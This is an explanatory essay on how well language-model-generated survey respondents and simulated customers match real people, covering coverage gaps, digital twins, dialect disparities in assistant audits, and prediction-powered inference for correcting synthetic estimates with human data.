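The most demanding check covers all of a respondent's answers together. Suppose half of a population supports a higher minimum wage and half supports stronger trade unions. Among 100 real people, 40 might support both, 40 oppose both and 20 support only one. If a simulation draws the two answers independently, only about 25 of 100 simulated people will support both. Each policy still has 50% support, but a campaign relying on the simulation would underestimate how many people support both.

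The usual procedure of asking each question in a separate session can directly cause this error, because only the persona connects a simulated person's answer on wages with their answer on unions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that among respondents with the same persona, the answers are then paired at random.

To measure the problem, they treat each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 questions. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For every real person, one finds the nearest simulated respondent, and then takes the distance that only 5% of the real people exceed. Dividing it by the same figure for the nearest other real person gives what they call the respondent coverage gap:

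$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

Here $H$ is the set of real people and $G$ is the simulated set. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. A value of 1.27 means the people it covers worst are 27% further from their nearest simulated counterpart than such people normally are from another human.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies. They gave the models up to eight attributes per persona and included a few of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt so that later answers could be consistent with them. They compared the models with three statistical generators that don't use a language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Another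 assumes the population is a mixture of two types of people. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of questions is related.

| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Same models after correcting each question's distribution | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
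| Mixture of two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, which produce people whose answers to different questions are unrelated. That comparison favours the statistical generators, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. The second row is fairer because the language models also get the correct distribution for each question. Their coverage is then slightly better than that of the independent draws but still worse than the copula's. The models do capture something of how opinions are related, but the table suggests surprisingly little.

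The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced people who were close to some real respondents but clustered around typical profiles, which left unusual respondents without a close match. In the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B produced many people unlike any real respondent. More reasoning, a full record of earlier answers and larger models such as GPT-5.4 helped in some cases, but no setting matched the copula. Comparing the correlations between questions in the simulated and human samples, a common alternative check, would not have revealed the problem. On one such measure, the independent draws scored about as high as one half of the human sample did against the other.

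Suchecki and Florès found a compatible result in European data. They calculated how many independent dimensions were needed to describe the variation in answers to their 15 questions. The answers from real people required nearly ten, while those from each model required about five. Someone who knows a few of a person's opinions can therefore predict the rest much better if that person is simulated. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues mapped the answers in each sample, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to choose both. The simulated maps bore little resemblance to the human one, although the simulated averages were often tolerably accurate.

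### How well a twin matches its original

The people in a simulated population could be realistic even if none of them resembles the individual they are based on. This matters for digital twins, which companies and researchers use to predict what a particular person would say.

In Singapore, the simulated respondents gave the same answer as their originals about 40% of the time. That is a poor result for the immigration questions, where random guessing among the three options would match 33% of answers on average. For the moral questions, guessing among ten options would match only 10%, but many of these questions have an answer that is easy to guess. The average for theft was 1.33 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least two thirds of people must have answered 1, the strongest condemnation. A model that always gives that answer would match all of them without using any information about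 the individual respondents.

The same problem affects the 85% figure for the interview-based simulations. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and people repeat their answer 85% of the time. A model that always predicts yes has a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.85 = 94%. Correlation is a better test of whether a simulation can tell people apart, because predicting the popular answer for everyone doesn't improve it. Interviews clearly worked better than demographic facts, but a simulation can reach 85% normalised accuracy with much less information about individuals than readers might assume from that figure. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues themselves warned that such simulations might predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the whole sample.

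Correlations between simulated answers and those of the individuals being simulated vary from study to study, and several large studies found low ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins built from rich data about each person. Suchecki and Florès report that the average correlation over its 19 preregistered studies was about 0.2. More data about a person improved the twins' ability to rank people, but the twins still did not reproduce people's exact answers.

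Suchecki and Florès's own simulated respondents had correlations of 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the people they simulated. Nearly all of this correlation comes from predicting what people with the same profile tend to say. Such people differ so much that even a perfect prediction from the profile alone would have a correlation of 0.44 with individuals' answers. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with this ideal prediction. If those answers reflected nothing about the individual beyond the profile, their expected correlation with the individual's answers would be 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, close to the observed 0.28. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 0.24, close to the observed 0.26. Suchecki and Florès advise against using these respondents as twins of individuals or to study differences within a segment.

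A person interviewed twice might give different answers without having changed their mind, and this unreliability limits how high any correlation can be. But it would also affect the perfect predictor, whose correlation was 0.44, and the models fell well short of that.

Accurate averages in a simulated survey are not evidence that the simulated respondents match the real individuals they represent. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by C. Wang that used the same European survey. Adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The match with individuals was negligible with or without the country, and the simulation was no more likely to match individuals on questions where it matched country averages.

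### Question order, wording and model version

All four checks test one prompt and one version of a model, and their results may change if either changes. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months. Researchers can't stop a developer from changing a commercial model, but recording the exact version at least shows them when it has changed.

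In the recent Singapore study, the simulated answers changed with how the questions were arranged. GPT-5.4 received the same personas and questions, either in separate sessions or together in one long prompt. On whether immigration increases crime, the simulated average was too favourable to immigration by 0.47 points in separate sessions and by 0.04 points in the long prompt. On asylum, the error fell from 1.24 points to 0.79. For several moral questions, including suicide and parents beating their children, the long prompt was less accurate. A researcher who tried only one arrangement could not tell how much the answers depended on it.

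The two arrangements erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions, so most of the error comes from the model rather than the order of the questions. Lam and colleagues recommend the long prompt because it is cheaper and at least as accurate overall. It lets each answer depend on the earlier ones, but this raised the share of answers that matched the original person by only one or two percentage points.

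Some sensitivity to question order is realistic, because real respondents remember their earlier answers. Survey researchers have studied the resulting effects for decades. But a model's order effects may not resemble human ones in size or direction. Kumagae and Kaneko deal with this by shuffling the questions, the persona's attributes and any answer options without a natural order. They also choose at random among three wordings of the instructions and three persona formats, so that no single arrangement determines the result. Reporting the results for each wording separately would also show readers how far the conclusions depend on the wording.

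Agreement between repeated runs of a simulated survey is only limited evidence that its results are accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They generated simulated respondents as a whole batch from one prompt, one after another, or by first writing a varied set of personas and then expanding it. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results very well without reproducing the human results equally well. A client who orders the same simulated study twice and gets the same answer learns that the procedure is stable, but would learn more by spending the second fee on a small human sample.

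## Testing assistants with simulated users

Companies also use synthetic subjects to test chatbots and customer-service assistants. A language model plays a customer with a persona and a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and exchanges messages with the assistant until the customer ends the conversation. Software then checks whether the assistant made the right changes to the order. To test fairness, an auditor repeats the same tasks with personas from different groups and compares the success rates.

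An auditor can inspect both résumés in a matched pair before the evaluator reads them. A simulated customer writes each message in response to the assistant, and its own errors can change the outcome. If the customer answers a vague question with its order number, email address and reason for the return, the assistant isn't tested on the partial answers a real customer might give. If the customer invents an order number, the assistant may fail because of that mistake. Either error affects all the later messages, and the auditor can find it only by reading the conversation afterwards.

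### How a simulator can hide a disparity

Suppose an assistant completes 80% of tasks when customers give all the details in one message and 50% when the details arrive in fragments. In this invented example, two thirds of group A write full messages, but only one third of group B do. The simulator plays both groups in nearly the same way:

| | Share writing full messages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
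| Real customers, group A | 67% | 70% |
| Real customers, group B | 33% | 60% |
| Simulated customers, either group | 60% | 68% |

The test shows no disparity, although group B's real success rate is ten points lower. The overall result also looks reassuring, because the true average is 65% if the groups are the same size.

### Real customers in four countries

The most direct evidence that this happens comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which real people replaced simulated customers. The researchers used retail tasks from τ-bench, a popular benchmark in which an assistant looks up and changes orders under a store's rules. They first had GPT-4o play both customer and assistant five times on each task. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five.

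People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria took over the customer's role and completed four tasks each, while GPT-4o remained the assistant. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 and over had only 22.

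Calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between real and simulated success rates across the six levels of difficulty.

| Customers | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
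| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Americans as a whole succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than five points below the simulated rate. The gap was this small only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated customers had never succeeded, real people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On moderate tasks, where the simulated rate was 60%, the real rate was 39.0%.

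Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers sorted them. A task that simulated customers complete 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs and being placed in the 0% group. So even a new batch of simulated customers would probably have completed some tasks in that group. The 21-point overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

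The simulated success rate was close to the actual rate for Standard American English speakers but more than ten points above the rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two dialect groups was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest. It remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulation could not have revealed this disparity because it used a single generic customer to represent everyone.

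The evidence about Indian English is weaker. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. The Indian group's calibration error equalled that of young AAVE speakers, but each group made only about 27 attempts at each level of difficulty. With so few attempts, chance typically shifts a success rate by 7 or 8 points, so small differences in calibration between the countries could easily be due to chance.

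The study also doesn't show that dialect caused the American gap. Race and dialect always went together, and the reported conversation statistics don't include how much AAVE people used in their messages. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They held the customer responsible for 62.2% of the failures with real customers and 40.0% of those with simulated ones. They did not break these figures down by group, so group differences in how people carried out the role-playing task might explain part of the American gap.

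*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on versions of real writing requests that differed in fluency. The models gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent versions.

Telling the simulator where a customer comes from did not reliably improve calibration. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a local first name and a city, calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Success rates with these simulated customers were 55.6% for India, 51.1% for Kenya and 47.8% for Nigeria. The rates with real people were less than 3 points apart, so the labels may have created a disparity, although chance could account for some of it.

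The choice of simulator affects the measured success rate almost as much as the dialect group does. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor who used different simulators for different groups could easily mistake such a gap for unfair treatment.

### Dialect in simulated speech

Models speak AAVE poorly, so having the simulator use it may not fix the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) asked models to write the next turn after each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAVE speakers. The instructions summarised what the speaker should say without mentioning dialect. The study then checked the responses for five grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be walking to school",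 which marks a habit.

Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained any of the dialect features, compared with 14% of the real ones. The 14% figure comes from 100 turns, so the true rate could be as low as about 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at recognising the features but used them least, so a model's ability to understand a dialect is poor evidence that it can simulate a speaker of it.

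Naming the speaker's race produces a different problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, told three models to give an interview as an African American man or woman from a particular city. They compared the results with real interviews:

| Sentences per 10,000 containing | Real speakers | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
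|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| multiple negation ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |

Two models overused "ain't", perhaps the best-known marker of AAVE, and all three underused multiple negation. In a sample of ten interviews per model, Dunlap and McCoy also found recurring stories about absent fathers, drug dealers and basketball as an escape. These patterns resemble the misportrayal described earlier. An assistant could pass a test with simulated customers like these and still misunderstand real AAVE speakers.

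### How SAGE assigns attributes

Simulators for commercial use often design the whole customer to fit the task. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with something the assistant should be able to do, such as comparing products. It turns this into a customer's goal and selects a relevant piece of company information, such as a catalogue entry.

The customer's attributes include demographics, personality and business details. Some come from a fixed list, such as whether the customer is new or returning. A language model makes up others, such as budget and industry, to suit the selected company information. It chooses the final values together so that they fit one another, then writes a description of the person. The values don't always fit. One customer, Zara Khan, is a 32-year-old man in Karachi who coordinates events and has a budget of $90,000 to $130,000, but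 Zara is usually a woman's name.

This procedure is well suited to finding faults. In 150 simulated conversations with a robot company's sales assistant, SAGE exposed an average of 38.6 different errors, compared with 14.0 in 150 conversations with real customers. But the real sample excluded conversations in other languages and those with fewer than 3 or more than 15 turns, which may have removed some of the customers the assistant served worst.

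For a fairness test, the auditor should fix the goal, budget and company information before assigning the simulated user to a group. Otherwise, a gap in success between groups may come from differences in their budgets.

Shea and colleagues warn that model-generated attributes may overrepresent majority groups. They add that models tend to imitate majority behaviour more faithfully than minority behaviour, and that naming a minority attribute can produce stereotypes. They use the attributes mainly to stress-test assistants and don't claim to reproduce a population.

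### Cooperative customers and difficult ones

A larger study examines how realistic simulated customers are but doesn't compare demographic groups. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States and 31 simulators work through the same 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

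The simulators were too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and it rarely sent the very short replies that made up 29.0% of human messages. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than human users did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role. A lower success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulator is more realistic.

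When the researchers compared separate batches of people with each other, the calibration error was still 8.1 points. It was 9.6 for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, so the best simulators came close to human consistency on this measure, even though they behaved quite differently from people.

In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, a more detailed prompt increased calibration error from 18 to 29 points. The prompt instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among humans, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among humans.

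*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a simulated user's behaviour can affect the result. It tested 20 current assistants on 806 tasks in areas such as health, coding and customer service, pairing each task with several personas. The personas differ in knowledge, openness and preferences, but not in protected attributes. In most areas, each assistant's first reply to a task is the same for all personas, so the conversations being compared start from the same point.

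In health consultations, every assistant covered more of the relevant questions with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried novice. The average gap was 7.08 points. The informed patient volunteered more of the medical history. In customer service, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 94.70% of self-doubting customers and 71.97% of those who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues picked this contrast because it was large, so it isn't typical. These gaps would become demographic disparities if real groups differed in such behaviour, but the study doesn't test whether they do.

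### Chatbots and recommenders

Some fairness tests keep the user's words identical and change only a stated identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier test that put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered less accurately when the biography described a user with less education or weaker English. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) cites an audit in which the user's identity changed the universities and neighbourhoods that a chatbot recommended, while the chatbot's explanations obscured the reason.

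These tests isolate the effect of the label, but they miss disparities that arise from what people write. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) replaced personas with 10,000 posts from 1,000 real people whose demographics were known from a survey. Three models repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100 to recommend. When the models saw only the text, they over-represented people aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented Black writers by 1.6 to 2.7 points. When the models were also given follower and like counts, stating the writers' demographics changed little.

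Much of the age gap probably comes from topics, since the models preferred news and social issues, which older authors wrote about more often. For medical chatbots, *MedRoundsQA* (2026) offers a compromise between identical wording and real people's text. Its simulated patients have identical clinical facts but differ in language proficiency, health literacy and tone. Wording can therefore affect the result while the illness stays fixed, but a model still writes the wording.

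### Checks on simulated users

A small human study in each group should use the same tasks and assistant as the simulation. Such a study is more useful for checking behaviour than for measuring the disparity. In the invented example, 50 people per group would estimate the gap in success only to within about 19 points, which is too imprecise to detect a real gap of ten points. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 350 people per group. But 50 per group would be enough to show clearly that group A writes full messages much more often than group B.

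Average message length can mislead when comparing simulated users with real ones. Simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* wrote 13.4 words per message, close to the 12.6 of Standard American English speakers and the 12.4 of AAVE speakers. The share of very short messages, which differed greatly in the larger study, is a better check.

Auditors should also compare types of failure by group. With simulated customers, GPT-4o took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong product, in 32.2% of tasks. With human customers, the rate was 25.2% for Standard American English speakers and 39.0% for AAVE speakers, so the simulated rate was too high for the first group and too low for the second.

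Audits should report simulator errors separately from assistant errors, and for each group. Suppose the simulator breaks its role in 2% of group A's conversations and 12% of group B's, and each break makes the task fail. An assistant that succeeds in 70% of conversations with either group when the simulator stays in its role would appear to succeed in 68.6% of group A's conversations and 61.6% of group B's.

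In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 conversations with simulated patients and found 96.9% of the patients' turns consistent with the medical record. If errors occur independently at that rate, a patient who speaks ten times has a 27% chance of contradicting the record at least once. Deng and colleagues report that 95.70% of their simulated conversations, on average across five areas, passed a check for consistency with the persona and the facts. GPT-6 Luna, one of the assistants under test, did most of the checking, and their main results include the conversations that failed.

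Passing such a check shows that the simulator followed its instructions, not that it behaves like a real member of the group. Ratings of realism have a similar weakness. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that clinicians may judge simulated users against therapy sessions, although people usually write to chatbots much more directly than they talk in therapy.

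## Correcting synthetic results with human data

A small human study can correct a simulation as well as check it. If people and a model answer the same question for the same individuals, a researcher can measure the model's average error and subtract it from the simulated result. With current models, the corrected result is usually only a little more precise than the human answers alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

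The main method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It uses a small set of people who have answered the question themselves and a much larger set of people for whom only background information is available. The model answers for everyone in both sets. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{average synthetic answer}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)}_{\text{average correction}}$$

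Here $Y_i$ is the answer of person $i$ in the small set of $n$ people, $X_i$ is that person's background, and $f(X_i)$ is the model's answer for that background. In the large set of $N$ people, $\tilde X_i$ is the background of person $i$.

Suppose 62% of the synthetic respondents in the large set favour a policy. In a separate sample of 400 people, 54% favour it, while 61% of their synthetic counterparts do. The model overestimates support among these people by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%. This is one point above the human figure because the model predicts 61% support in the sample and 62% in the large set. The method assumes this difference arose because the sample contains too few supporters by chance.

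The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

More synthetic answers shrink the first term almost to zero, but only more human respondents or better predictions can reduce the second. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, without assuming anything about how the model works.

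### What 400 people are worth

The full correction can make an estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, $\lambda$, that sets how much the model counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{small}}\right)$$

Bars denote averages over each set. A weight of 0 leaves out the synthetic answers, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With unlimited synthetic answers, the best weight is the covariance between human and synthetic answers divided by the variance of the synthetic ones. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between human and synthetic answers gives a best weight of 0.31.

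| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 54.0% | ±4.9 points |
| Full correction | 55.0% | ±5.7 points |
| Best weight | 54.3% | ±4.7 points |

The full correction has a wider margin of error than the human data alone, because subtracting a poor prediction adds noise. In this example, the correction would narrow the margin only if the correlation between synthetic and human answers were above about 0.5.

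At the best weight, the variance is $\operatorname{Var}(Y)(1-r^2)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation. The estimate is therefore as precise as one from a larger human sample, whose size is called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation | 400 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.44 | 496 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited synthetic answers. Several studies of digital twins and simulated respondents described earlier found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3. In the European data, the best possible prediction from the profiles would have reached a correlation of 0.44, so no model could have used those profiles to increase the effective sample by more than about 24%.

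A corrected average can still be accurate when the synthetic answers are flattened. The ideal model for this correction would give the average answer for each background, even though its answers would vary far less than people's. But the correction leaves the individual synthetic answers unchanged, so estimates of the spread of opinion, or of the relation between two questions, need separate corrections.

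### Results on two American surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on one question about diet and two about economics and politics. They generated answers in four ways and used data from 100 people for the correction. Before correction, the average error for each way was between 35% and 86% of the true value. With the best weight, it fell to between 3% and 5%.

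That improvement comes mostly from the human data. The average weights on the model were 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05, so the corrected figures were close to what the 100 people's answers alone would have given. The gain in effective sample size is a fairer measure of the model's contribution, and it was at most 14% and averaged 7% for the best approach. With a weight of 1, the effective sample shrank by 32% to 43% on average, equivalent to losing that share of the interviews.

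The largest gain came from the diet survey, where the model saw a description of each person's eating habits based on an earlier food diary. The method is most promising in cases like this, where a panel already holds detailed records on thousands of people but only a few have answered the new question. Krsteski and colleagues used small or inexpensive models, and newer ones may predict somewhat better, though people answer inconsistently, which limits how well any model can predict.

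### The conditions behind the guarantee

The people surveyed and the large set must come from the same population. Four hundred students can't correct a national estimate unless the researcher can weight them to match the country. The backgrounds in the large set must also be accurate. Suppose a model invented them and made the personas too left-wing, so that 66% favoured the policy instead of 62%. The full correction would then give 59%, because the 400 people reveal errors in the model's answers but not in the make-up of the large set.

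The model must also not have learned from the 400 answers. If a researcher trains it on them, or picks the prompt that reproduces them best, its error on those people will be smaller than its error on everyone else, and the correction will be too small. Setting aside some people for training avoids this but leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a more efficient method, in which the researcher trains the model on some of the people, measures its errors on the rest, and then rotates the groups so that everyone's answers are used for both training and correction.

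Both sets of generated answers need the same prompt, settings and model version. The researcher should generate them at about the same time, because a commercial model can change from month to month.

Even when these conditions hold, a single corrected estimate can be wrong by chance, because the guarantee is about how the method performs over many samples. The method's margins of error are also approximations, and they are less accurate when the sample includes very few people.

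### Each group needs its own people

A correction calculated for the whole population can make one group's figure less accurate. Suppose 360 of the 400 people belong to a majority group and 40 to a minority. The model overstates support by 8 points in the majority and understates it by 2 in the minority, so its overall error is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from both groups' figures corrects the overall figure but changes the minority's error from −2 points to −9.

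In the diet survey, for example, Krsteski and colleagues found that one overall correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. For men, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7%.

The remedy is to estimate a separate correction for the minority from its own 40 members. At a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from 44 people, and the margin of error on an evenly divided question shrinks from about ±15.5 points to ±14.8. The minority most needs the added precision, but the model adds the equivalent of only four people to it, compared with 40 for the full sample.

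The real gain is probably smaller still. Across a whole population, part of the correlation between synthetic and human answers comes from differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Within one party, party membership can't help predict how people's answers differ. Models may also be less accurate for small groups, as with the Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 in the Singapore study that Lam and colleagues cite. If the correlation among the 40 people is only 0.1, the synthetic answers add the equivalent of less than half a respondent.

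### The mixed-subjects design

Simulated experiments also need human data because models produce significant effects too easily. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model.

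Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to this problem. People's answers remain the standard, and the model's predictions serve as additional, less informative observations. The researcher randomly assigns people to conditions, has the model predict answers in each condition, and corrects the estimated effect with the people's answers. The paper also shows how to calculate how many people to recruit and how many predictions to buy on a given budget.

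Suppose surveying a person costs $5, a synthetic answer costs one cent, and the correlation between human and synthetic answers is 0.3. Surveying 400 people would cost $2,000. The cheapest way to get the same precision is to survey about 369 people and generate about 2,600 synthetic answers, including one for each person, for a total of about $1,870. Cheaper synthetic answers would barely lower the total, because almost all of it pays for people.

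In the largest demonstration, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions, using the formula for a finite number of predictions. Gaining 1,275 decisions may be worth the effort in a large study, but the same percentage gain would add the equivalent of only about 13 people to a study of 100.

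Researchers running a randomised trial can use a model to predict each participant's outcome from information collected before treatment, then adjust for the prediction in their analysis. This adds no synthetic people to the trial. Random assignment makes the predictions similar on average in the treated and untreated groups, so even poor predictions need not bias the estimated effect. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) applies this approach to text, such as written records, that standard statistical models can't easily handle. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports more precise estimates in simulations modelled on a real trial.

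### Better prompts, training and personas

Other remedies are meant to improve the synthetic answers before any analysis. They can be useful, but none guarantees that the next result will be right.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Some of the pull towards socially acceptable answers | Most of that pull, and the model's ignorance of a group |
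| Fine-tuning on survey data | Errors on questions and populations like those in the training data | Errors on unfamiliar questions |
| Matching personas to a population | The mix of ages, parties and so on | Wrong answers from correctly described people |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average error in a chosen estimate | The individual answers, and every estimate without its own correction |

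Even highly accurate synthetic labels need correction. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's yes-or-no labels matched human ones 90% of the time. A regression using those labels was biased by roughly 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. Small errors cause large problems when they are related to the characteristic under study, such as party or race.

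In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether prompts could reduce the tendency of synthetic respondents to give socially acceptable answers. They put ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies to 5,441 synthetic respondents. Nine of the questions had a side that counted as more socially acceptable, such as support for spending more to help people pay for health insurance. On average, all three models they tested leaned towards that side.

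The first row of the table shows how far the synthetic answers were from the human ones in this respect, where 1 is the full range. The other rows show how much each prompt changed that distance, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks a change too consistent across the nine questions to be easily explained by chance.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
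| Original distance | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Ask what "this respondent" would think | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Tell the model to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Ask for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Asking about the respondent in the third person worked best, but it reduced GPT-4.1-mini's distance by only a little over a fifth. Asking for sincerity, a standard technique with people, made that model worse. Reversing a question's meaning, which was possible for six questions, increased the average distance for all three models.

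The acceptable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the better prompt may partly be correcting a political lean. A smaller lean also doesn't always mean a closer match to human answers. On income inequality, a fuller rewording brought GPT-4.1-mini's lean closer to people's but moved its overall distribution of answers further from theirs.

Fine-tuning models on survey answers has produced larger improvements. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes how Kolluri and colleagues trained two open models on about 2.9 million answers from social science experiments. The models' prediction errors on experiments they hadn't seen were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's.

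The gain from training on human survey data depends on how closely the new question resembles the training data. Krsteski and colleagues trained models on earlier rounds of the surveys they were simulating. For the diet question, which was the same in both rounds, the error was 7%, compared with 7.6% from reusing people's previous answers. On the two opinion questions, which were new, the errors were 34% and 63%. A model trained on a separate set of opinion polls missed average calorie intake by 181%.

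When human answers are scarce, most of them should go to the correction. With 1,000 people to divide in the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues found the smallest error when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Larger training shares made estimates more precise on average, but also increased error and made the gain less certain.

A researcher with human data may not need a language model to make the predictions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's answers to 14 questions in a Taiwanese election survey from their backgrounds and their answers to 28 other questions. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method that combines many decision trees, was right 58.3% of the time after training on data from about 960 people. The best of three language models, with no such training, was right 52.1% of the time, and always guessing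 the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the random forest was right 56.1% of the time and the language models 23.3%. Prediction-powered inference works with predictions from any source, so a researcher can compare both methods and use the one whose predictions correlate better with people's answers.

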